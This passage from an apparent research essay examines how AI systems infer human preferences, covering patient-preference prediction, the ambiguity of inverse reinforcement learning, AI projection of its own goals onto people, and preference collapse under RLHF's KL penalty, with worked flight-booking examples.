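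The rule was as accurate as the surrogates, even though only the surrogates knew the patients. But the two methods are wrong about different patients. In one of the surveys behind the rule, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule will be wrong about every patient who does want that, whereas some of those patients will have a relative who knows this or would want the same.

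More detailed predictors might reduce such errors. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a survey of 110 to 130 questions linking people's age, education, health, religion and values to the treatments they would accept. Starke and colleagues tested a machine-learning version in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Its average accuracy in predicting preferences about treatment for cardiac arrest reached 70.6%, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. This is lower than the 2007 figure, but the questions were different, so it doesn't mean that the new method is worse. According to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a summary from the Technical University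 of Munich, the system did as well as the participants' relatives or better.

Some critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from their age or religion fails to respect them as an individual, even if the prediction is correct. In response, Earp and colleagues propose further training a language model on material written by or about the patient, but they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Such a model could reintroduce self-anchoring, because few people write much about ventilators or feeding tubes, and where the material gives no guidance, the model would have to rely on the dispositions it already had.

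Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them in decisions about future care, and reported 86.7% agreement with it. The result is encouraging for a prototype, but the sample was tiny, and the figure isn't comparable with surrogates' 68% accuracy, which comes from thousands of predictions checked against patients' separate answers. No method can be checked in the case that matters most, because a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot confirm what they would have wanted.

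### Which conditions carry over to an AI

Projection helps people because they resemble those they are guessing about. The case of an assistant with an arbitrary reward is closer to the snack simulations with random preferences, where relying on oneself made guesses worse. Devaine and Daunizeau's argument doesn't apply to the assistant either, because its attitude to delay, unlike a traveller's patience, wasn't shaped by waiting in airports.

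A language model learns from text by people who have had experiences such as waiting in an airport, so its dispositions contain some of the evidence that lets people use themselves as a guide to others. But this evidence comes from many writers, so it is closer to knowledge of what is popular than to one person's taste.

People's lasting bias towards their own preferences would be even less useful to an AI. In the simulations, it helped only because learners made random slips, which the bias steered towards the likelier answer. A program that always picks the option with the most evidence behind it makes no such slips. Its own preferences could still be useful as a prior, but letting them influence the choice again after it has updated that prior would only add error.

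Relatives who project their own wishes onto patients err in different directions, since one patient's daughter may want every treatment and another's may want none. If a single AI advised every hospital and projected its own preferences, its errors would all be in the same direction. A rule based on what most patients want has the same problem, but it at least starts from patients' preferences.

People often project because they have no better information. Developers usually have better information or could collect it, so an AI that infers people's preferences from its own values should be compared with a population prior. Relatives, who share a background with the patient and know them personally, were only as accurate as a crude rule of that kind. An AI with neither advantage would probably do worse than the rule if it relied on its own values.

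## Inverse reinforcement learning: where the AI's own goals and habits enter

Patients in the surrogate studies stated their wishes, so researchers could check each prediction against an answer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has only behaviour to go on. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form, which keeps a posterior over all the reward functions that might explain the behaviour:

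P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

Most later methods produce a single best guess because that is easier to compute in large problems, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

An AI's own aims can enter the prior, the last factor in the formula, if the AI assumes that people's reward functions resemble its own. Its habits can enter the likelihood if it judges how probable an action is by what it would have done. The AI may therefore start with no assumptions about a person's goals and still interpret everything they do as if they shared its habits.

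### One behaviour, many explanations

In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this as a general problem. It describes a person as a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever procedure turns wants into actions, including every bias and slip, and an observer sees only the actions.

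Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight, however many layovers it has. At least four pairs fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|
| To save money | Picks the best flight for her | The cheapest flight |
| To avoid layovers | Takes the top flight on a list sorted by price | A nonstop flight |
| Nothing in particular | Books the cheapest flight out of habit | Any flight |
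| To spend as much as possible | Picks the worst flight for her | The most expensive flight |

Shuffling the list would test the second explanation. The other three predict the same choice from every possible list, so no booking could distinguish between them.

Some of the ambiguity in IRL is milder than this. Doubling every number in a reward function, or adding ten to each, leaves the person's ranking of flights unchanged, so nobody needs to know which version is right. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour when a person chooses perfectly. Observing more varied choices helps narrow these down. If the traveller would pay somewhere between 40 and 160 dollars to avoid a layover, seeing whether she accepts a nonstop flight for 100 dollars extra would halve the range. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that when the planner is also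 unknown, even an observer who could predict the person's every move could not work out the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the person's behaviour given a reward function is undefined until somebody decides how probable each planner is. They also use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Regret is the difference between what the best course of action would have given the person and what they got.

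### Priors meant to favour nothing

Developers can't make these assumptions neutral just by choosing a flat prior, because what counts as flat depends on how they describe the preference. When every price from 40 to 160 dollars per layover was equally likely, the travel assistant's estimate was 100 dollars. The developers might instead record how many layovers the traveller would accept in return for 1,000 dollars. If every number from 6.25 to 25 is equally likely, the middle is about 15.6 layovers, or 64 dollars each. They might also treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that 40 to 80 dollars is as probable as 80 to 160, and then the middle is 80 dollars. An assistant using the first or third prior would book a nonstop flight that costs 70 dollars extra, but one using the second would not.

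A maximum-entropy prior is the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If the only known fact is the range, the result is the flat prior again, and it depends on the description in the same way. Adding a fact, such as the average traveller's price, makes the prior more informative, but that fact has to come from data about travellers. In the popular method called maximum-entropy IRL, "maximum entropy" refers to the behavioural model, which assumes that people pursue reward while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The method doesn't necessarily use a neutral prior over what they want.

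More bookings would bring the three flat-prior assistants into agreement, because they disagree only about a price. More bookings would not help with an unknown planner. The traditional remedy for that problem is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They argue that a sensible account of a person, with ordinary goals and a few familiar biases, is usually longer than a contrived one.

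A reward function and planner that together reproduce a person's behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because they contain enough information to generate it. Some contrived pairs come very close to that minimum, needing little more than a record of the behaviour and a few lines of code. One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that outputs the observed behaviour regardless of reward. Another combines a reward function that gives one point for whatever the person actually does, and none for anything else, with a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A sensible account has to describe the person's goals and biases separately, so it is more complex.

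Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible account and have the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by about one instruction. The explanation that a traveller competently saves money is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the traveller tries to waste it but always fails.

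Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these results are partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. What makes a language "reasonable" is an open question. Still, a designer who chose the language to get the right answer would be supplying the missing assumption themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions about people's goals or planning that it can't get from watching them.

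### Using one's own reward as the prior

An AI can easily assume that people want what it wants. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes giving language models a motive of kindness, defined as the drive to maximise another individual's reward. The model can't observe that reward, so Hewson uses the model's own reward function in place of the person's and the model's own policy to predict the person's behaviour.

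During training, the model would answer a prompt and then write the user's next message, in effect writing what it would say in the user's place. A program would swap the name labels so that the user's imagined message appears under the model's name, and the model's reward function would score the result. Training would then make answers that lead to high scores more likely.

No real user's wants enter this loop, so the anchor weight is 1 and more conversation would not reduce it. The reward function is also an odd substitute for those wants. Part of it comes from RLHF, which scores how much people like an assistant's answers. Applied to a user's messages, it would treat users as well served when they write like a good assistant. If an unhappy user types "still broken", the score might fall because the message is curt and unhelpful, but an equally unhappy user who was polite might score higher.

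Hewson concedes that the assumption of shared wants "will be far from the truth" whatever motives developers give the model. Hewson proposes learning each person's policy and reward function from what they do, using network weights that are as unrelated as possible to the model's own behaviour. The paper reports no experiments. A prior can also come from the behaviour of many people or, in inverse reward design, from the reward function a designer wrote, which is treated as evidence of what the designer meant.

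### Why projection works among people

People face the same ambiguity about one another but seldom notice it. When a colleague kicks a jammed printer, her co-workers conclude that she is angry, without considering that she might like paper jams and express it by kicking. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other to be irrational and often agree in these judgements. They reason that, since behaviour alone can't justify the judgements, people must share assumptions that do.

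Projection would explain where the shared assumptions come from. People seem to judge others' motives with much the same mental processes they use to judge their own, and evolution has made those processes similar in everyone. An onlooker who asks what would make her kick a printer therefore gets a good clue to her colleague's state of mind. She also knows from her own experience that anger makes people do things that don't help, so she can tell that the colleague wants a printed page and is going about it badly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, she has guessed both the reward function and the planner.

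A flight-booking program's own goals can't usefully explain why a person would kick a printer. Its developers could instead use what people say about each other's wants and mistakes as evidence. This approach depends on people's judgements being correct as well as widely shared. Those judgements vary somewhat between cultures and individuals, and if everyone made the same mistake, the developers would see only agreement.

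### Reading actions through one's own policy

The likelihood depends on a behavioural model, and the most common one assumes that people make mistakes but that costly mistakes are rare. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action to the person)

The value includes any future reward the action leads to, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose what is best for them.

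The choice of β can matter as much as the prior. Suppose the traveller turns down a nonstop flight that costs 100 dollars extra, and the assistant assumes that flying nonstop is worth either 60 or 150 dollars to her, with equal probability. If β is 0.05 per dollar, she would turn the flight down 88% of the time if the value is 60 and 8% of the time if it is 150, so the assistant's probability for 60 rises to 92%. If β is 0.01, she would turn it down 60% and 38% of the time, and the probability rises only to 61%. If developers set β by how reliably the assistant picks its own best option, it would treat one careless booking as stronger evidence of her preferences than it is.

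*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) goes further and uses the AI's entire policy as the behavioural model. An agent using this method, called Self Other-Modeling, plays two-player games on a small grid. Each agent has a private goal, such as collecting coins of a certain colour, and the best move depends on both goals. The agents can see the whole board and each other's moves but can't communicate.

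Each agent uses the same network, with the same weights, to choose its own moves and to infer the other player's goal. To choose a move, the agent enters the state of the board, its own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal, and the network outputs a probability for every move. To infer the other player's goal, the agent runs the network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. The network then outputs the probability that the agent itself would make each move if it were in that position and had a particular goal.

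At the start of a game, the guess gives every goal equal weight. After each move by the other player, the agent adjusts the guess, usually in ten small steps, to make that move more probable according to its own network. The agent then assumes that the other player has the goal with the most weight and chooses its own next move accordingly. The network's parameters change only after the game, when ordinary reinforcement learning updates them according to the reward.

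Even with a neutral prior, the method projects, because it uses the agent's own policy as the likelihood. A bad prior loses influence as observations accumulate, but the errors from a bad behavioural model can grow. Suppose an agent would go left 80% of the time if it wanted orange coins and 20% of the time if it wanted cyan ones. Its partner wants cyan but has a habit of going left 60% of the time. In ten typical moves, the partner goes left six times and right four times. Each left move multiplies the odds of orange over cyan by four, and each right move divides them by four, so the agent ends up 94% sure that its partner wants orange. After twenty such moves, it is 99.6% sure.

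The method did well in the actual games. Raileanu and colleagues compared it with three other designs and with an agent that knew the other player's true goal. The first design had no model of the other player. The second learned to predict the other player's next move as a side task, and the third used a separate network for those predictions and passed that network's internal state to the policy.

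The coin game is cooperative. Twelve coins in three colours lie on an 8 × 8 grid, and each agent gets one colour as its goal. Both agents receive the same reward, which rises with the square of the number of coins collected in each goal colour and falls with the square of the number in the leftover colour. Agents using Self Other-Modeling earned more than agents using any of the three alternatives. They picked up clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the leftover colour, while the other agents picked up about equal numbers of both. Agents using the two designs that predicted moves were right about half the time, but they never learned to use those predictions to tell useful coins from harmful ones.

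In the recipe game, two agents compete for ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. Self Other-Modeling won 75% to 80% of its games against the three alternatives, which won 15% to 20%. It lost by a wide margin to the agent that knew its opponent's goal. In the door game, an agent can reach its goal only while its partner stands on the matching switch, so one of them has to give up its goal and work out the other's. Self Other-Modeling still did best on average, but its lead over the designs that predicted moves was smaller. Across the three games, it identified the other player's goal and kept that answer to the end about 60% to 80% of the time.

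These results show that an explicit guess about a partner's goal is more useful than a forecast of the next move. They are weaker evidence about how well an agent's own policy stands in for somebody else's, because the players had far more in common than a person booking a flight has with the software. They learned in the same small worlds, by the same method and from the same kinds of reward. In the recipe game, the self-modelling agent started from a trained copy of an agent with no opponent model, and that agent was then one of the opponents it beat. The door game also suggests that this similarity mattered, since an agent can recognise a partner heading for a switch only if it has learned to play that role itself. Raileanu and colleagues list both partners unlike the agent and good performance with new partners as goals for later work.

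### What a wrong behavioural model costs

Mathematics can help determine how wrong a behavioural model can be before it spoils the inference. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study this for the standard models, assuming the algorithm has unlimited data. They ask whether the same behaviour is best under the inferred reward function as under the true one. A stricter test is whether both functions rank every possible policy in the same order.

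An algorithm that assumes people always choose what is best for them is not robust to any departure from that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still recommends the right behaviour as long as the person tries every option at least occasionally and picks the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. However, it ranks all policies correctly only if β is the only thing it gets wrong about the person. An assistant that only has to book the best flight could therefore manage with a rough model of its user, but an assistant that has to choose between two imperfect flights may need a more accurate model.

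No standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The traveller might accept a six-hour layover because it earns points towards a free flight next year, which will be worth 300 dollars to her when she takes it. If the assistant assumes that she values next year's benefits at 95% of their full worth, it can infer only that she would pay less than 285 dollars to avoid the layover. If she values them at 50%, the limit is 150 dollars. Skalse and Abate remark that researchers typically pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. A developer who reuses the rate from the assistant's own training would be assuming that the traveller discounts future rewards as the assistant was trained to.

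The same goes for beliefs about the effects of actions. Hong and colleagues mention a person who steers a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. A robot that understands the controls, and assumes that the person does too, will mistake a fumbled movement for a deliberate one and infer the wrong goal. The robot is projecting its knowledge, which it can do even if it has no goals of its own.

An AI can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan call this error choice set misspecification. Suppose the traveller looks at three flights in an airline's app and books the cheapest, which has a layover. The assistant has searched forty flights and found a nonstop on another site for only 10 dollars more. If it assumes that she had the same forty options, it will infer that she wouldn't pay even 10 dollars to avoid a layover. Because she once paid 40 dollars to avoid one,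 it may also infer that she is erratic, lower its β for her and learn less from her later bookings.

Skalse and Abate's test is strict because it requires exactly the same best behaviour or exactly the same ranking. They expect a discount rate close to the true one to give roughly the right answer, but leave the proof to later work. Hong and colleagues directly study how the error in the inferred reward function depends on the error in the behavioural model.

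In their worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can still lead the AI to infer a badly wrong reward function. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, then for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs such a person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the AI observed and almost nowhere else. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data set so precisely.

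The hopeful result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to wants. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a mathematical version of this condition, called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The error in the model is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, the same measure used in RLHF's KL penalty. The constant c is large if a small change in what the person wants would noticeably change how likely the observed behaviour is. Halving the model's error then halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In their experiments on small grids and in a spacecraft-landing video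 game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, both for simulated biases and for one derived from real players.

This justifies work on better models of people, but it is little help for an AI that uses its own policy as the model. The limit loosens as the policy departs from the person's behaviour, and a program's policy may be far from it. The proof also assumes that, given a correct behavioural model, only one reward function fits the data best, so it doesn't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

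### Do language models think people are too rational?

Language models also learn models of human behaviour from text. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem offered two gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 10 dollars. A simple standard of rationality is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule.

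When the models reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, their predictions were far closer to the rule than people's choices were. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Larger models generally assumed more rationality. The correlation with the rule rose from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Assuming too much rationality still gave better predictions than skipping the step-by-step reasoning, which lowered GPT-4o's correlation with people's choices to 0.48 and led GPT-4 Turbo to sometimes ignore the probabilities altogether.

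Projection is one possible explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, its choices were nearly as rational as its predictions, with a correlation of 0.90. But the predictions might instead come from the text it learned from, since Liu and colleagues point out that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of that text. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and they matched people's actual choices better. So the model could predict choices unlike its own, but it didn't do this when asked about people.

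The researchers also tested the reverse inference, from choices to wants, using 47 choices between bundles of sweets from an earlier psychology experiment. Someone who takes one blue sweet over a red and a green one together probably likes blue more than someone who takes blue over red alone. GPT-4o ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to what Bayes' rule implies for a nearly rational chooser. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation with people fell to 0.87.

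People thus expect others to choose rationally, and models make the same inferences from choices as people do. This weakens the case for relying on shared human judgements to tell wants from mistakes, because people agree about what a choice reveals even though their own choices between gambles follow the rational rule only loosely. The sweets experiment compared rankings with one another and with rational models but didn't measure what the choosers really liked, so it can't show how often the shared inference is wrong. Even so, a travel assistant that assumes its user always knows what she is doing would treat a flight she booked by mistake at midnight as evidence that she likes that kind of flight.

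All five of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models mostly measure how they choose for themselves, which matters here only if they project those choices onto people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, make risky choices fairly close to those of an agent that maximises expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that such models maximise expected gains unless their instructions set another task. If such a model used its own choices to predict people's, it would overestimate how rational people are.

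Newer models don't choose rationally in every setting, however. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade instead of a practical need. People shift in the same direction. According to economic theory, they do so because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price, but the researchers found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing they analysed. The shift apparently has a different cause in these models than in people, which is another reason not to use a model's choices as a guide to a person's.

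Two sets of tests come closer to measuring what models expect of people. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too, everyone picks 0. People typically pick between about 22 and 33. Of 28 models available in October 2025, 21 picked clearly higher numbers against people than against other AIs. Their median pick was 20 against people and 0 against AIs.

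An answer of 20 is the best choice if the others average 30, so these models predicted realistically how people play and did not assume that people reason as they do. Kim takes the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could also have learned from written accounts how people usually play this much-studied game. Either way, models can keep their expectations of people separate from their own strategy, at least when the prompt identifies the other players. A prompt to interpret somebody's bookings contains no such reminder that people make mistakes.

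*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against records of real people. In the same guessing game, the best models won only 17% of their games against human players. Given an individual player's earlier moves in economic games, the best model's forecast of the next move was off by an average of 17.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. General-purpose models predicted people's average answers better than the variation among them. Across nine tasks, Claude Opus 5's average prediction was off by about a quarter of the human standard deviation, but its predictions varied only 53% as much as people's answers. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the human variation but was worse at predicting individuals.

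Huang and colleagues report how large the errors are, but not whether each one makes people look too rational or too irrational. Their results therefore neither confirm nor overturn the 2025 finding. They do show that leading models still expect people to be more alike than they are.

Other games suggest that models differ from people in ways besides being too rational. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites studies in which more capable models moved towards the theoretically rational strategy and away from human play. Its own experiments included a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot and a selfish player would normally pay nothing. People contributed less as the game went on, but models of every size kept their contributions steady or raised them. A model that expected people to behave as it did would have overestimated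 their generosity.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that language models misinterpret what people want because they infer it directly from what people do. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, can lead to this mistake. Suppose the traveller refuses a non-refundable ticket that would save her 100 dollars, although she almost never cancels. She may value the peace of mind, in which case the assistant should stop offering such tickets. Or she may be overestimating a small risk, in which case she might appreciate a reminder of how rarely she cancels. Her bookings fit both explanations. The assistant could ask her, but it would still have to assume something about how well people can explain their own choices.

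## The KL penalty in RLHF: staying close to the current model

In RLHF, people say directly which of two answers they prefer, so the method relies less on interpreting behaviour than inverse reinforcement learning does. The model's own habits affect the result later, when the model is trained to satisfy the estimated preferences and the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy made just before this training began.

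### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward of π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

The reward comes from the reward model, and developers choose β, which sets how strongly to penalize departures from the reference model. (This β is different from the one that measured how consistently a person chooses.) The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / reference(y)) over the responses y that the new policy produces. For a response that has become twice as likely, this log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero.

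A little algebra gives the best policy. Dividing the whole expression by β doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves the average of

reward(y)/β + log reference(y) − log π(y)

The first two terms together are the logarithm of reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β). Let Z be the sum of that product over all possible responses, and define a new policy

π*(y) = reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is then log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

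Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^(reward/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training with the penalty amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute exactly. In this view, a model can fail because its developers defined the wrong target or because training didn't reach the target they defined.

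### A prior over what the model does

The prior in this formula describes how the model behaves rather than a belief about what people want. Suppose travellers ask an assistant which flight to book. Response A recommends the cheapest flight, which has a layover, and response B recommends a nonstop flight. A prior over what travellers want would give the probability that they prefer A to B. The reference model's probability for A measures only how often the model recommends the cheapest flight, which could reflect something it learned about travellers or a habit it picked up in training.

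The two kinds of prior respond differently to data. A prior over wants loses influence as observations accumulate. In RLHF, more comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but the reward still enters the formula once, divided by the same β. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of B − reward of A)))

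If 70% of people prefer B, the true gap between the rewards is log(70/30), or about 0.85. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this gap more accurate but doesn't change the gap itself, so the reference model has as much influence after a million comparisons as after a hundred, like the anchors with fixed weights described earlier.

For two responses, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the exact result of perfect training:

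odds of B over A = reference odds × (share preferring B / share preferring A)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model recommends the cheap flight (A) 90% of the time and the nonstop flight (B) 10% of the time, so its odds for B are 1 to 9. With β = 1, the new odds are 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27, and the trained model recommends the cheap flight about 79% of the time, although most people prefer the nonstop one. With β = 0.1, the factor 7/3 is raised to the tenth power, which is about 4,800. In Bayesian terms, this counts the evidence ten times. The model then recommends the nonstop flight about 99.8% of the time, so the minority's preference almost disappears. The difference between the two results comes entirely from β, since the people and the reward model are the same in both cases.

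The table shows how often the trained model gives response B when 70% of people prefer it.

| β | Reference gives B 10% | Reference gives B 50% | Reference gives B 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.28 | 70% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

A developer who wanted the model to give B 70% of the time would need a β of 0.28 in the first column and 1 in the second. No β would work in the third column, because even a very large penalty only holds the model at the reference model's 90%. Since the same β applies to every prompt, tuning it can't remove the bias in general.

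*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At these values, the trained model nearly always chooses the response most people prefer, provided the reference model gives both responses a reasonable chance. With longer responses, the reference model often makes one far less likely than the other, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose A and B are each 100 tokens long and the reference model gives each token of B a probability 10% lower than the matching token of A. The reference odds against B are then about 38,000 to 1. Even with β = 0.1 and 70% of people preferring B, the trained model would choose A over B about 89% of the time.

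### Two routes to collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for when a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. The researchers trace this to the reference model. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the reference model's relative probability for one response over the other was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. The researchers suspect that length differences are partly responsible, since longer texts generally have lower probabilities.

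A perfect reward model would not remove this bias. The 70/30 example already assumes one, and the result still depends on the reference model. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, a measure that compares two policies through the ratio of their probabilities, doesn't help either. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's probabilities remain in the solution for the whole family. The KL divergence does match people's preferences when β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split, but other f-divergences generally don't, even under those conditions.

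Some later writers instead attribute preference collapse to removing the KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make this claim in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, and credit the finding to Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues do show that if 51% of people prefer one response and training only maximises the average reward, the best policy gives that response every time. But they use this case to show why training needs some form of regularisation (a term that restrains the policy), and then argue that the usual KL penalty introduces a bias of its own.

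Both explanations are correct under different conditions. Without a penalty, the response with the highest reward gets all the probability, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others'. A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. If the penalty is strong or the reference model heavily favours one response, the reference model's most likely response can dominate instead.

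Which effect is stronger for any two responses depends on whether the reward gap divided by β is larger than the logarithm of the reference model's odds. In the flight example, these are 0.85/β and log 9 (about 2.2), which are equal when β is about 0.39. At higher β the model mostly recommends the flight it favoured before training, and at lower β it mostly recommends the one people prefer.

When people are evenly split, the reward gap is zero and the outcome depends only on the reference model, at any positive β. An assistant that began by recommending the cheap flight 90% of the time would keep doing so, even if half of travellers preferred the nonstop one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identifies both this problem and the exponential effect of a small β. It concludes that the loss of variety follows from the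 objective itself, so a better training algorithm would only reach the same narrow target more reliably.

### Training a model to match preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term that would make the trained model's probabilities equal to those implied by the reward model. They wrote down the condition that such a term must satisfy, which turned out to be a differential equation, and solved it. Apart from additions that don't affect the best policy, the only solution is −log π(y). Training then maximises the average of

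reward(y) − log π(y)

The second term rewards the model for responses it rarely gives. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the responses are. The best policy is proportional to e^(reward) and doesn't depend on the reference model, so in the flight example, the assistant would recommend the nonstop flight 70% of the time, whatever it did before.

In this pure form, the method produced bad text. One fine-tuned Llama model wrote the word "thank" over and over. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of fluency for which lower is better, rose from about 7 with standard RLHF to 2,344. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on ordinary answers may give nonsense a reasonable score. Without a reference model, nothing else in the objective rules out nonsense.

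Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Their conditional version uses the matching term for responses that have a high enough probability under the reference model, and the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. In theory, the trained model then matches people's preferences among the responses that pass the filter. The filter still depends on the reference model, so a good answer in a style that is improbable under that model remains at a disadvantage.

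They tested the method by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their method, a reduction of about 29%. On OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, or about 41%. The Llama comparison used β = 1. At β = 0.1, closer to normal practice, the method's best setting reduced the divergence from 1.53 to 1.33, or 13%.

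The Llama run that reached 1.57 also had drawbacks. Its average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The model matched the reward model better but gave less varied responses, possibly because the filter concentrated its output on texts that the reference model was already likely to produce. The test also doesn't measure whether the reward model represents people's preferences accurately.

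Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. One part of the penalty spreads probability over many responses, and the other keeps the policy close to the reference model. Standard RLHF gives both parts the same weight, β, so developers who weaken the pull of the reference model also lose variety. With separate weights, a for variety and b for closeness, the solution for two responses becomes

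odds of B over A = (reference odds)^(b/a) × (share preferring B / share preferring A)^(1/a)

In the flight example, a = 1 and b = 0.1 would make the assistant recommend the nonstop flight about 65% of the time, close to the 70% who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best when a was between the standard setting and full matching, because quality fell when a was too large.

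GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel that model's bias against them. All responses that count as good then become equally likely. This suits a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules, but it would turn a 70/30 split into 50/50 if both responses counted as good.

### What the penalty protects

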